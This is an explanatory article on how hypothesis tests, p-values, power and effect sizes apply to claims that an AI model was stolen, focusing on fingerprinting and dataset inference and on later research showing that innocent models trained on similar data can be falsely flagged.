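# Statistical tests for claims that an AI model was stolen: p-values, false-positive rates, effect sizes and sample sizes

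## What does an accusation of model theft claim, and what can a hypothesis test add?

Model ownership resolution uses technical evidence to decide whether one party's AI model came from another party's model or private data. Disputes arise because models are expensive to build and cheap to reuse. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Training a large language model from scratch costs millions of dollars. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out that fine-tuning, which means training finished weights a little further for a new purpose, takes orders of magnitude less computing. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe three parties to a dispute: an accuser who owns the source model, a suspect who holds the model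 in question, and a judge.

The owner's evidence is usually that the suspect model resembles the owner's more closely than seems natural, either in its outputs on the same inputs or in its weights. A hypothesis test replaces that impression with the probability that an independent model would show at least as much resemblance. An independent model is one whose developer used neither the owner's model nor the owner's private data. Calculating the probability requires a description of how such a model would behave, and producing that description is much of the difficulty.

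### Four acts under one name

In the simplest form of model theft, an insider or intruder copies the weights file, and the suspect runs the model as its own product.

Fine-tuning a model in breach of its licence requires no break-in, because the owner has already published the weights, with conditions on their use. Nikolić and colleagues describe a typical scenario in which a company releases a language model under a restrictive licence, and a start-up downloads it, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained its own model from scratch. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for recognising copied language models, cites a real case in which a Stanford student group reportedly plagiarised a model called MiniCPM.

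In model extraction, the copier sends inputs to a model that the owner offers as an online service, collects the answers and trains a new model on them, all without access to the original's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that exact recovery of the original is impossible in general, so the attacker aims for a different model that performs similarly on the task. Distillation is the broader term for training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, so the word alone doesn't imply wrongdoing. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026), which reports one company's complaint about distillation, calls it common industry practice.

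Finally, someone who obtains the owner's private training data can train a new model on it without using the owner's model. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, treat this as theft too. They argue that every stolen copy, however it was made, contains direct or indirect information from the owner's training set, and they test the suspect model's behaviour for traces of that data.

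These acts leave different traces, so tests for them use different definitions of "derived". Shao and colleagues count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of the source model's learned parameters. Read literally, that covers copying and fine-tuning but excludes a new model trained on the source model's answers or the owner's data. Maini and colleagues ask whether any of the owner's private knowledge went into the training, by whatever route. If a start-up trained a model from scratch on the owner's leaked dataset, the model would therefore be independent under Shao's definition but stolen under Maini's. An accuser who reports a positive test has to say which of the acts the test was designed to detect.

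No statistical test can establish that the derivation was wrongful. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor faced reports that its model Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Composer 2 did descend from Kimi, with a great deal of further training; VentureBeat describes a fourfold scale-up in training compute. But Moonshot said publicly that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A perfect test would have detected the derivation even though there was no theft. An owner alleging theft must separately prove, from licences and contracts, that the use was not permitted.

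### What the owner can observe

The owner's choice of test depends on access to the suspect model. With black-box access, the owner can only send queries and read the outputs, usually through an API (the interface that customers' software uses to reach a hosted model). Some services return a probability for each possible answer, while others return only the answer, which gives the owner less information. With white-box access, the owner can read the model's weights and architecture. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the model's intermediate computations and gradients in white-box access. Gradients measure how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

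If the suspect has published its weights, the owner can download them and has white-box access. If the suspect sells only a hosted service, the owner is limited to queries unless the suspect opens the model to inspection. Maini and colleagues imagine such an inspection taking place before a neutral arbitrator, such as a court, with both sides providing their models.

White-box comparison is generally more dependable than black-box comparison. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to the stability of weights, whereas outputs vary from one query to the next. But in the experiments of *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, white-box methods designed for text models had little success at identifying models that also handle other kinds of input. Many disputes also concern hosted models, where the owner of the allegedly stolen model can only send queries and read the answers.

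### Ten secret questions

Suppose a model's owner writes ten multiple-choice questions that have no right answer, such as which of four invented names best suits a river. The model answers each one consistently, and the owner keeps the questions and answers secret. This set of inputs and expected answers is called a fingerprint. The owner then asks the suspect model the same ten questions, and eight of its answers match.

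Whether eight matches is a lot depends on how often an independent model would match. Nikolić and colleagues point out that no fixed percentage of matching outputs shows that one language model came from another, because unrelated models also match now and then. So the owner has to state what results to expect if the suspect model is independent. This is the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent, and that an independent model has one chance in four of matching on each question, regardless of whether it matched on the others.

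The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. "At least as extreme" means eight, nine or ten matches, since only an excess of matches would point to copying. If q is the chance of a match on one question, then

P(8 or more) = 45·q⁸·(1−q)² + 10·q⁹·(1−q) + q¹⁰

where 45 and 10 are the numbers of ways to choose which eight or nine of the ten questions match. With q = 0.25 the sum is about 0.0004. An innocent model of the assumed kind would do this well about once in 2,400 attempts.

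To turn a p-value into a decision, the owner needs a cut-off called the significance level, written α. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that α is part of a study's design and must be fixed in advance, while the p-value is computed from the data. Suppose the owner chooses α = 0.01. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of six or more matches is about 0.02, which is above α, and the probability of seven or more is 0.0035, which is below it. The owner therefore makes an accusation only if there are at least seven matches, so eight is enough.

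Such a rule can produce a false positive (Type I error), which is an accusation against an independent model, or a false negative (Type II error), which is a failure to detect a derived one. Nikolić and colleagues mention that false positives can lead to lawsuits and force developers to withdraw and retrain a model, while false negatives leave breaches undetected. The significance level is meant to limit false positives. Power is the probability that the test detects a model that really is derived, and it depends on how much of the fingerprint remains in the copy. If a derived model still agrees with the owner's on 80% of such questions, it will reach seven matches 88% of the time, so the power is 0.88. If heavier fine-tuning has cut the agreement to 60%, the power drops to 0.38 and the test misses most copies.

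Effect size is the size of the difference. In the example, the suspect matched on 80% of the questions against an assumed 25%, a gap of 55 percentage points. The p-value depends on both this gap and the number of questions, so a smaller gap can have a lower p-value. A suspect that matched on 300 questions out of 1,000 would have a gap of only five points but a p-value of about 0.0002, lower than for eight out of ten. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn that any effect, however tiny, can yield a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

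### The same eight matches, with different innocent models

The 25% figure came from counting the options, which would be safe if the owner had drawn the expected answers at random. But the owner's model chose them after training on a large body of text, and another developer may have trained on much the same text. Two such models could both prefer the name that sounds more like a river. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that their own test can produce false positives because models trained on similar data can behave alike even when neither was derived from the other.

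Now suppose that innocent models with similar training match on half of the questions. With q = 0.5, the formula gives 56/1,024, or about 0.055. The suspect's answers are the same, but a result that looked nearly impossible for an innocent model would now occur for about one in eighteen. That probability is too high to meet even the lenient cut-off of 0.05.

An owner who set the threshold at seven matches, expecting to accuse fewer than 1% of innocent models, would accuse 17% of them. Asking more questions raises this false-positive rate, because a larger sample more reliably detects any departure from the null hypothesis, including one unrelated to copying. With 100 questions and the same mistaken 25%, a test at α = 0.01 would accuse more than 99% of these innocent models.

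So α is the false-positive rate only if the null hypothesis describes innocent models correctly. The calculation that gave 0.0004 accounts for luck over ten questions but assumes a fixed match rate of 25%. Real innocent models may have a different match rate, and the rate may vary from one model to the next. For an innocent suspect, whether a published test accounts for these possibilities matters more than how small its p-value is.

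Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, so a small one does not show which of them is false. In the example, the false assumption might be independence, the 25% figure, or the treatment of the ten questions as separate trials, which would fail if five of them were variants of one question. The calculation also assumes that the owner did not try a hundred questions and present only the ten with the best results.

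### When the test does not reject

If innocent models match half the time, eight matches out of ten give a p-value of 0.055. The owner cannot reject the null hypothesis, but this result does not clear the suspect. Eight is also the most likely score for a derived model that agrees with its source on 80% of the questions. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, and the same data may be just as consistent with many other hypotheses. Maini and colleagues reflect this in their definition of the owner's test, which allows only two outcomes: a finding that the suspect used the owner's private knowledge, with a false-positive rate below α, or "inconclusive". The test cannot return a verdict of "independent", and if its power is low, it will return "inconclusive" for many real copies.

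A p-value of 0.0004 means that if the suspect were innocent, matches at least this strong would occur 0.04% of the time. It does not mean that the suspect has a 0.04% chance of being innocent. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how likely derivation was before the test and how often derived models score this high. The confusion is common among people trained in statistics. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every kind of group. In one of those studies, two questions asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability, and only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists got both right.

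## How can a handful of private training examples expose a copy?

Dataset inference is a test for model theft that uses the owner's private training data instead of secret questions. Maini and colleagues introduced it in 2021, along with the claim that an accuser needs to reveal only a few private examples. They concluded that owners could claim theft with more than 99% confidence after exposing 50 training images, and in most of their experiments ten images brought the p-value below 0.05. Keeping the number small matters to the owner because every private image used in the test must be shown to the suspect or a judge.

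### Training moves the boundaries

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" and "truck". If every possible picture is a point in a space, the classifier divides that space into regions, each assigned to one class, and the borders between classes are its decision boundaries. A picture's prediction margin is its distance from a boundary, which is how much the picture has to change before the model gives a different answer.

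Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model more certain of the right answer on each training picture, which also moves the boundaries of the wrong classes away from those pictures. Pictures outside the training set have no influence on the weights, so on average they lie closer to a boundary. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Is this model mine?*, a plain-language account of the method, stress that this is only an average. The margin, or distance to a boundary, varies so much from picture to picture that the difference appears only over several of them.

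Membership inference, an older technique, tries to decide whether a particular example was in a model's training set. It is normally a privacy attack by an outsider who doesn't know the answer. In dataset inference, the owner already knows which pictures trained the original model, and tests whether the suspect model has larger margins around those pictures than around comparable pictures that nobody trained on. An independent model should have trained on neither group, so its average margins should be about the same for both.

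To be comparable, the private and public sets must come from the same distribution, since a mismatch can bias the test (*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, 2025). If an owner's private photographs were all sharp and the public ones blurred, an innocent model might well have larger margins around the sharp ones.

### Why one example says little

Maini and colleagues proved their claim for a simple linear classifier. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The signal features equal y times a fixed vector u, so they identify the label perfectly. The D noise features, n, are random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², unrelated to the label.

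Training starts from zero weights and visits each of the m training examples once. Each visit adds the example's features, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The weights on the noise features therefore end up as the sum

w = y₁n₁ + y₂n₂ + … + yₘnₘ

and the margin of any example is

y·f(x) = c + y(w·n)

where c is the contribution of the signal and is the same for every example. For an unseen example, n is unrelated to w, and the second term averages zero. For a training example, w contains that example's own noise. Multiplying the two gives a sum of D squares, each averaging σ². So the expected margin is larger on training data by exactly

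gap = Dσ²

The gap exists because training added each example's noise to the model's weights, even though the model learned nothing useful from it.

But w also contains the other m − 1 training examples. Their noise adds random terms that cancel on average but not in any single case, giving the margin a standard deviation of about σ²√(mD). The gap is therefore about √(D/m) standard deviations, a number that shrinks as the training set grows.

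Maini and colleagues work this out for D = 900 and m = 50,000, figures they chose to resemble a standard collection of handwritten digits. The gap is 0.134 standard deviations, so the margins of training and unseen examples overlap almost completely. They give the probability of correctly classifying a single example as "training" or "unseen" as 0.526, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The formula in their theorem, Φ(√(D/2m)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, gives about 0.538 instead. This is the chance that a random training example has a larger margin than a random unseen one, whereas the printed figure roughly matches the success rate of a cut-off halfway between the two averages, Φ(½√(D/m)).

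### Why many examples say a lot

Averaging shrinks the random terms without changing the gap. If the owner averages the margins of k private examples and subtracts the average for k unseen ones, the standard deviation of the difference is σ²√(2mD/k). Maini and colleagues let the owner use the whole training set, so k = m and the standard deviation falls to σ²√(2D), which does not depend on the size of the training set. A cut-off at half the gap then lies √D/(2√2), or 10.6, standard deviations from either average, so the probability of a wrong decision is about 10⁻²⁶.

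That figure uses all 50,000 private examples. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) redid the derivation for an owner who reveals only k of them, and the distance to the cut-off becomes √(kD/8m) standard deviations. With k = 10, the distance is 0.15 and the owner decides correctly about 56% of the time. By the same formula, the owner would have to reveal roughly 2,400 examples to be right 99% of the time.

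The theory explains why aggregation works, but not how ten images could be enough. Maini and colleagues argue that the linear case is the hard one, because models with more parameters memorise more of their training data. That is plausible for deep networks, which have far more capacity to fit individual images, but the ten-sample claim still rests on experiments.

### Measuring a margin in a deep network

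The owner can compute the margin directly from a linear classifier's output, but has to search for a deep network's boundaries because they have no simple formula. The search method depends on the owner's access to the model.

With white-box access, Maini and colleagues use MinGD, which follows the model's gradients to find the smallest change to a picture that makes the model answer with a chosen wrong class. It repeats the search for ten wrong classes and measures the change in three ways, giving 30 distances per picture: the sum of the changes to all pixels, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. On a dataset with 100 classes, it targets only the ten classes to which the model assigns the highest confidence.

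The black-box alternative, Blind Walk, needs only the model's answers. The owner picks a random direction, adds noise to the picture in equal steps along it until the label changes, and uses the distance covered as a proxy for the margin. The owner takes ten walks with each of three kinds of random noise, which again gives 30 distances, and abandons a walk if the label has not changed after 50 steps. Testing 100 pictures this way took fewer than 30,000 queries.

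Blind Walk usually gave a clearer result than MinGD, even though MinGD has full access to the model. Maini and colleagues conjecture two reasons. The first is adversarial examples, which are small, carefully chosen changes that make a model misclassify even pictures it trained on. A training picture may be far from the point where the model's answer changes in nearly every direction, but close to it in a few. MinGD would find those few directions and report a small distance, while random walks would mostly miss them and measure the typical distance, which is what training increased. The second is that gradient searches are prone to numerical problems.

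### From thirty distances to a verdict

The 30 distances together are called an embedding. Before any dispute, the owner trains a small two-layer neural network, called a confidence regressor, to turn an embedding into a single score. The owner uses their own model to measure embeddings for private training pictures and for public pictures, then trains the regressor to score the private ones low and the public ones high. Nobody else sees the private data at this stage, so the owner can use as much of it as they like.

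Some of the test's strength must come from this step. In the linear theory the owner compares raw margins, whereas the regressor has learned from many examples which combinations of distances separate pictures the model was trained on from pictures it wasn't. The owner is relying on a copy having the same pattern.

Then comes the test itself. The owner picks equal numbers of private and public pictures, measures their embeddings on the suspect model, and runs them through the regressor. The null hypothesis is that the public pictures do not score higher on average than the private ones. A two-sample t-test compares the difference between the averages with the amount of variation in the scores:

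t = (mean public score − mean private score) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/k)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and k is the number of pictures in each. The test is one-sided, because only higher public scores count as evidence of copying. With ten pictures in each group, t has to exceed about 1.73 for a p-value below 0.05, and about 2.55 for one below 0.01.

Suppose the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the averages differ by 1.0, then t = 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.006, which counts as "stolen" at the 1% level. A difference of 0.2 gives t = 0.56 and a p-value near 0.29, which is "inconclusive". The plain-language account by Maini and colleagues wrongly defines the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

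The p-value accounts only for chance in which pictures were chosen. It assumes that an innocent model's true averages are equal, but Szyller and colleagues built innocent models whose averages differed.

### Results with ten images

Maini and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two standard collections of colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Each has 50,000 training images, which served as the private data. The images fall into ten classes in CIFAR10 and 100 in CIFAR100.

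Maini and colleagues then created copies in several ways. The simplest was the owner's model, unchanged. For fine-tuning, the thief had the model's weights and trained them further on public images that the stolen model had labelled. For distillation, the thief had the private images and trained a smaller model to imitate the owner's outputs on them. Another thief with the private images trained a different architecture from scratch. The "zero-shot" thief had the owner's model but no real images, and distilled the model using synthetic inputs, an attack the researchers devised specifically to evade their test.

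The last two attackers could only query the model, using 500,000 unlabelled public images similar to those in CIFAR10. The label-query attacker received only the model's top answer for each image, while the logit-query attacker received its full set of predictions. As a control, Maini and colleagues tested an independent model trained on separate data.

The table gives the results with ten private images. Each cell shows the effect size, followed by the p-value in brackets. The effect size is the mean public score minus the mean private score, on the regressor's scale. Each p-value combines 100 repeats of the test on resampled images.

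| Suspect model | CIFAR10, MinGD | CIFAR10, Blind Walk | CIFAR100, MinGD | CIFAR100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 0.838 (10⁻⁴) | 1.823 (10⁻⁴²) | 1.219 (10⁻¹⁶) | 1.967 (10⁻⁴⁴) |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.832 (10⁻⁵) | 1.839 (10⁻²⁷) | 1.047 (10⁻⁷) | 1.423 (10⁻¹⁰) |
| New architecture, private data | 0.645 (10⁻⁴) | 1.400 (10⁻¹⁰) | 1.016 (10⁻⁶) | 1.471 (10⁻¹⁴) |
| Distillation on private data | 0.586 (10⁻⁴) | 0.778 (10⁻⁵) | 0.362 (10⁻²) | 1.098 (10⁻⁵) |
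| Zero-shot distillation | 0.371 (10⁻²) | 0.406 (10⁻²) | 0.466 (10⁻²) | 0.405 (10⁻²) |
| Label-query extraction | 0.475 (10⁻³) | 1.006 (10⁻⁴) | 0.270 (10⁻²) | 0.107 (10⁻¹) |
| Logit-query extraction | 0.563 (10⁻³) | 1.048 (10⁻⁴) | 0.385 (10⁻²) | 0.184 (10⁻¹) |
| Independent control | 0.103 (1) | −0.397 (0.675) | −0.242 (0.545) | −1.793 (1) |

The evidence is strongest when the thief took the weights or trained a new model directly on the private images. Fine-tuning hardly weakened the evidence on CIFAR10, but this fine-tuning was mild. It lasted five passes over the public images and used labels from the stolen model, so it was unlikely to change the copy's answers much.

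The weakest results are in the bottom right of the table, where Blind Walk did not detect either query attacker on CIFAR100 at the 0.05 level; both p-values were around 0.1. MinGD did better, with p-values around 0.01, but it needs the suspect model's weights. An owner who suspects a rival of extracting a model through an API will often have only API access to the rival's model. Ten images were therefore not enough on the harder dataset in the setting that best fits such a dispute. Maini and colleagues say that this kind of theft leaks much less private knowledge, because the thief only uses the owner's model to label other pictures, and that it takes many more queries and so costs the thief more.

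Their paper gives most p-values only as powers of ten. A value printed as 10⁻² could be slightly above or below 0.01, so those cells may not pass a test at the 1% level.

None of the four control results comes close to supporting an accusation, but Szyller and colleagues point out that the control model had trained on the same public images that the owner used to train the regressor. If so, the public images, not the owner's private ones, were part of that model's training data, which would explain why three of its four effect sizes are negative, one of them strongly. A developer who trained on separate data would not get this advantage.

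Two other datasets gave similar results. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, the full copy had an effect size of 0.950 and the query attackers about 0.51, all with p-values of 0.01 or lower. The digits are easy enough to classify that a thief could extract a model with 90.2% accuracy by querying the owner's model with random noise, and the test detected that copy too. Maini and colleagues also mixed part of the private SVHN data into a training set that the thief already owned. With ten revealed samples, the p-value was 0.008 when the thief used 30% of the private images and 0.31 when the thief used none.

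Another experiment used three published models that had all trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and treated one as the owner's. The test linked the other two to the dataset with effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.09 and p-values of 10⁻³ or lower, which shows that even large training sets leave a measurable trace. The ImageNet experiment covered only outright use of the data and included no attackers who copied a model by querying it and no independent model.

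These results all date from 2021 and concern image classifiers, mostly for pictures 32 pixels across. The method depends on a fixed list of classes and inputs that can be changed by small amounts of noise. Text has neither property in the same form, and Maini and colleagues left language models to future work.

### Do copies always inherit the trace?

A copied weights file keeps its traces of the owner's training set. Evidence since 2021 is mixed on whether a model trained only on another model's answers also has those traces.

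In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained "teacher" classifiers on one set of images and "student" classifiers on the teachers' answers to a different set. The students never saw the teachers' training images, yet many of those images were almost as easy to identify as the teacher's training data after distillation as before. One of them was a red parrot. From predictions on ten other pictures, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten showed birds. The most informative showed other things with similar red colouring, which the teacher was more likely to label as birds if it had trained on the parrot. This is good evidence that a teacher's answers carry traces of its private data. But the attack was less successful on average after distillation, and it needed about 100 specially trained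 models for calibration, which dataset inference does not require.

Language models can leak in a related way. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found that such students can reveal which extra records their developers gave the teacher during distillation. This is not quite the same as inheriting the teacher's own training set.

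For image generators, however, one study found that the trace of the original training images disappeared when a new model was trained only on the stolen model's output. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step and reconstruct their training pictures more accurately than unseen ones. The owner kept 5,000 CIFAR10 training images private as evidence. Success was measured by the AUC, the probability that a random training image scores as more familiar than a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.982 for the owner's model and at least 0.976 after fine-tuning or random changes to the weights. Jiang and colleagues then trained a new model on 50,000 pictures generated by the stolen model, and its AUC was 0.492, no better than chance.

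The two findings are compatible because classifiers and generators differ. A classifier's output on someone else's picture reveals something about where its boundaries lie, while a generated picture may reveal very little about how well the generator could reconstruct a particular training image. An "inconclusive" result therefore means less when the alleged theft used the model's outputs than when it used the weights.

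### Encoders, which have no boundaries

The original test relies on the decision boundaries between classes and on prediction margin, so it cannot run on the many image models that do not sort pictures into classes. Self-supervised encoders, for example, train on unlabelled pictures and turn each one into a representation, a list of several hundred or more numbers that other software can use. Companies sell access to encoders, and thieves can copy them by collecting the representations.

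*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the margin with a measure of how typical a representation is. An arbitrator with access to the suspect encoder and the private data splits that data into two parts. The arbitrator runs the first part through the encoder and fits a Gaussian mixture model, a combination of bell-shaped distributions, to describe where representations of training pictures tend to fall. The arbitrator then compares how well the mixture fits representations of the second part and of unseen pictures. If the encoder learned from the private data, the second part should fit better. A one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level decides between "stolen" and "inconclusive".

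For an owner's encoder trained on CIFAR10, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸¹. Encoders stolen from it had p-values from 0.04 down to about 10⁻⁶, depending on which pictures the thief used as queries, and two independent encoders had p-values of 0.37 and 0.30. Copies stolen from an ImageNet encoder all had p-values below 0.001, but one of the two independent encoders came fairly close to being wrongly accused, at 0.075. A thief might try to disguise a copy by shuffling the numbers in a representation or padding it with zeros, but neither defeated the test.

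Dziedzic and colleagues took more care than the original work to use comparable data. They note that the standard SVHN training and test images come from different distributions, so they merged the two sets and split them again at random. But their independent encoders had trained on entirely different datasets. An encoder that a competitor trained on very similar images would be a harder case.

The encoder test also needs far more private data. Dziedzic and colleagues used half of the CIFAR10 training set to fit the mixture model and the other half for evaluation. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 images for each purpose. Using this much private data is tolerable only because a trusted arbitrator sees it and the suspect does not. They attribute part of the difficulty to encoders overfitting less than ordinary classifiers, which makes their responses to training and unseen images more similar.

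Later versions for other kinds of model differ more from the original method. According to *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), the tests for language models and image generators build on features from membership inference attacks suited to each type of model. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, extended the idea to models that make predictions from tables of data. No single signal separated training tables from others well, so they combined signals from a pool of 678 and reached an AUC of up to 0.99 for some models. They test whether an entire table was in the training data, so the owner submits the whole table rather than ten rows.

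## Why can an innocent model fail the test?

Maini and colleagues designed dataset inference so that an owner testing at significance level α would falsely accuse less than a fraction α of independent models. Szyller and colleagues checked this on the suspect an owner is most likely to accuse by mistake, a rival who has built a similar model from similar data. The test gave a false positive on both datasets they tried.

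### Two halves of one training set

Szyller and colleagues randomly divided CIFAR10's 50,000 training images into two halves. The owner trained a model on one half, which served as the private data, and an innocent party trained a model on the other. The public data was CIFAR10's standard test set of 10,000 images. Szyller and colleagues then tested the innocent model with Blind Walk, the version of the test that needs only a model's answers. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR100, and changed only the division of the data in the original software.

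The table gives the results with ten private images, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows the effect size, followed by the p-value in brackets.

| Model | Trained on | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | Private half | 1.62 (10⁻¹⁸) | 1.80 (10⁻³⁰) |
| Innocent party's model | Other half | 1.14 (10⁻⁸) | 0.32 (10⁻²) |
| Control, as in 2021 | Public images | −0.29 (0.46) | −0.37 (0.67) |

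The innocent party never used a private image, yet on CIFAR10 its model showed 70% of the effect of the owner's model. In the 2021 experiments, models stolen by querying the owner's model showed slightly smaller effects than the innocent model, although the two sets of experiments used different amounts of training data and their scales may not match exactly. As the number of revealed images rose to 100, the p-value fell for the innocent model as well as for the owner's, which strengthened the false accusation.

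The last row of the table shows why the 2021 experiments did not reveal this problem. Their control model had been trained on the public images used in the test, so it would have passed even if the test wrongly flagged every other innocent model as stolen. It was also a much weaker classifier, with 64% accuracy on CIFAR10 against 87% for the other two.

Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes for these false positives on CIFAR10. First, they added images from the innocent party's half to the public data used to train the regressor, in case it had overfitted to the public images. The innocent model's effect size fell to 0.83, but its p-value also fell, to about 10⁻¹¹. Second, they gave the regressor four layers instead of two, in case it was too simple. The effect size was then 0.84 and the p-value about 10⁻⁷. They concluded that avoiding these false positives remains an open problem.

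### What the linear theorem proves

Szyller and colleagues also make a theoretical argument about the linear classifier that Maini and colleagues analysed, which has D noise features. They object that the 900 noise features in the original illustration can make the classifier inaccurate. If the signal is weak by their definition, the classifier's accuracy on unseen examples is at most Φ(10/√D), which is 63% for D = 900 and 99.9% for D = 10. A stronger signal would allow more noise, but under their weak-signal assumption an accurate classifier needs a small D.

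If the owner reveals k private examples, the probability of accusing an innocent model is then

P(false accusation) = 1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

With D = 10 and m = 50,000, this is 0.49 for ten examples, hardly better than chance. It is still 0.31 for 10,000 examples and 0.13 if the owner reveals all 50,000.

These probabilities depend on where the owner puts the cut-off. The theorem uses a cut-off halfway between the average result for an innocent model and the average for a stolen one, which balances false positives against false negatives. An owner who fixes α at 0.05 would use a different cut-off. In the linear model, private and public examples come from the same distribution, so an innocent model's average margins on the two sets differ only by chance. A t-test would therefore wrongly flag 5% of innocent models, however many examples the owner revealed. So the theorem doesn't show that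 a test with a fixed α exceeds its stated false-positive rate. But fixing α would lower the test's power. By the same formulas, the owner would detect a real copy about 5% of the time with ten examples, 26% with 10,000 and 72% with all 50,000.

The theorem also doesn't explain what happened on CIFAR10. The false accusations it describes come from an unlucky choice of examples and become rarer as k grows. In the experiment, however, more examples strengthened the accusation, which suggests a constant difference between the private and public images.

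### What the theorem for deep networks proves

A further theorem concerns deep networks. Szyller and colleagues conclude from it that dataset inference produces false positives with probability at least one half, regardless of how many examples the owner reveals. The theorem takes two networks with the same structure, one trained by the owner and one by an innocent party on separate data from the same distribution. It states that, with probability at least one half, their expected margins p are nearly equal:

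|E[p(owner's model, x) − p(innocent model, x)]| ≤ ε

This compares two models on the same pictures, whereas dataset inference compares two sets of pictures on the same model. If the bound holds for both the private and the public pictures, the gap between private and public margins can differ by at most 2ε between the two models. When ε is small, the test can hardly distinguish the models, so it will probably give the same result for both, either stolen or inconclusive.

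The theorem's assumptions favour the second outcome. If the private and public pictures come from the same distribution, an innocent model's gap is zero on average. The owner's gap must then also be close to zero, so if anything the theorem implies that the test would miss a real theft (a false negative).

The proof also treats both trained networks as copies of one set of weights with small random changes, sized so that the outputs barely move. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on different pictures need not be that close. The "one half" is the probability that the random changes stay within bounds, which is unrelated to the test's false-positive rate. The case against dataset inference rests on the split-data experiment, which is strong evidence without the theorem.

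### Why two unseen sets can differ

The innocent party's model trained on neither the private half nor the public test set. If both sets were random samples from the same population, and the software treated them identically, their average margins should have differed only by chance. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ makes chance a poor explanation, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

Szyller and colleagues do not establish what caused the false positives. The private and innocent halves both came from CIFAR10's training set, while the public images came from its separate test set. If the training images resemble one another slightly more than they resemble the test images, the innocent party trained on images more like the private ones than the public ones. The software may also have prepared the two sets differently, or the regressor may have adapted to the private images it later scored.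 A cleaner experiment would shuffle all the images together before dividing them into private, innocent and public sets, and would not train the regressor on images used in the final test. If the false positives disappeared, the comparison set would be at fault, not dataset inference itself.

An owner in a real dispute may have the same problem. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy synthetic data from one vendor, which generates a separate dataset for each client from the same distribution. Each company's data is private, but a model trained on one dataset would probably perform better on the other than on ordinary public data.

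Even a small mismatch between the two sets can make an innocent model fail if the sample is large. Suppose the model's scores on the two sets differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With ten examples in each set, t averages only 0.22 and the model seldom fails. With 1,000 in each, t averages 2.2, and the model would fail about 83% of the time at a p-value cut-off of 0.1. This is a particular concern for language models, because their tests typically use hundreds or thousands of passages.

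### Language models need text that nobody trained on

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. It replaces margins with 52 membership scores for each passage. Many of these measure how well the model predicts the passage, since models tend to predict their training text better than other text. To test a model, a book's author, for example, provides a suspect set of published passages and a held-out set of unpublished ones. A linear regression is fitted on part of each set to weight the scores so that they separate the two sets. A one-sided t-test then compares the weighted scores of the remaining passages, and a p-value below 0.1 is taken as evidence that the model was trained on the suspect set.

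In the 2021 method, the regressor learned from the owner's model, but here it learns from the suspect model. It will therefore pick up anything that distinguishes the two sets on that model, including differences in writing style. For this reason, Maini and colleagues require the sets to be identically distributed and the held-out set to be strictly private. They suggest earlier drafts of a book could serve as the held-out set.

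They tested the method on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The test detected the training text in all 20 parts of the Pile that they tried. To look for false positives, they compared two halves of the Pile's validation text, which Pythia had not trained on, and every p-value was above 0.5. These values are high partly because of their rule for combining ten repeats of the test, which turns ten p-values of 0.5 into 0.999. The larger limitation is that two halves of one collection meet the requirement of identical distribution almost automatically, while an author's drafts and published chapters may not.

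The same paper shows that a mismatch can badly mislead a simpler test. Maini and colleagues applied Min-K%, a membership inference method that looks at the words to which a model assigned the lowest probability, to Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set and Wikipedia text written after Pythia's training. Pythia had trained on neither, but the method scored the older text as more likely to be training data, with an AUC of about 0.7. When the training and validation text came from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5, which showed that the method had detected the age of the text rather than whether Pythia had trained on it.

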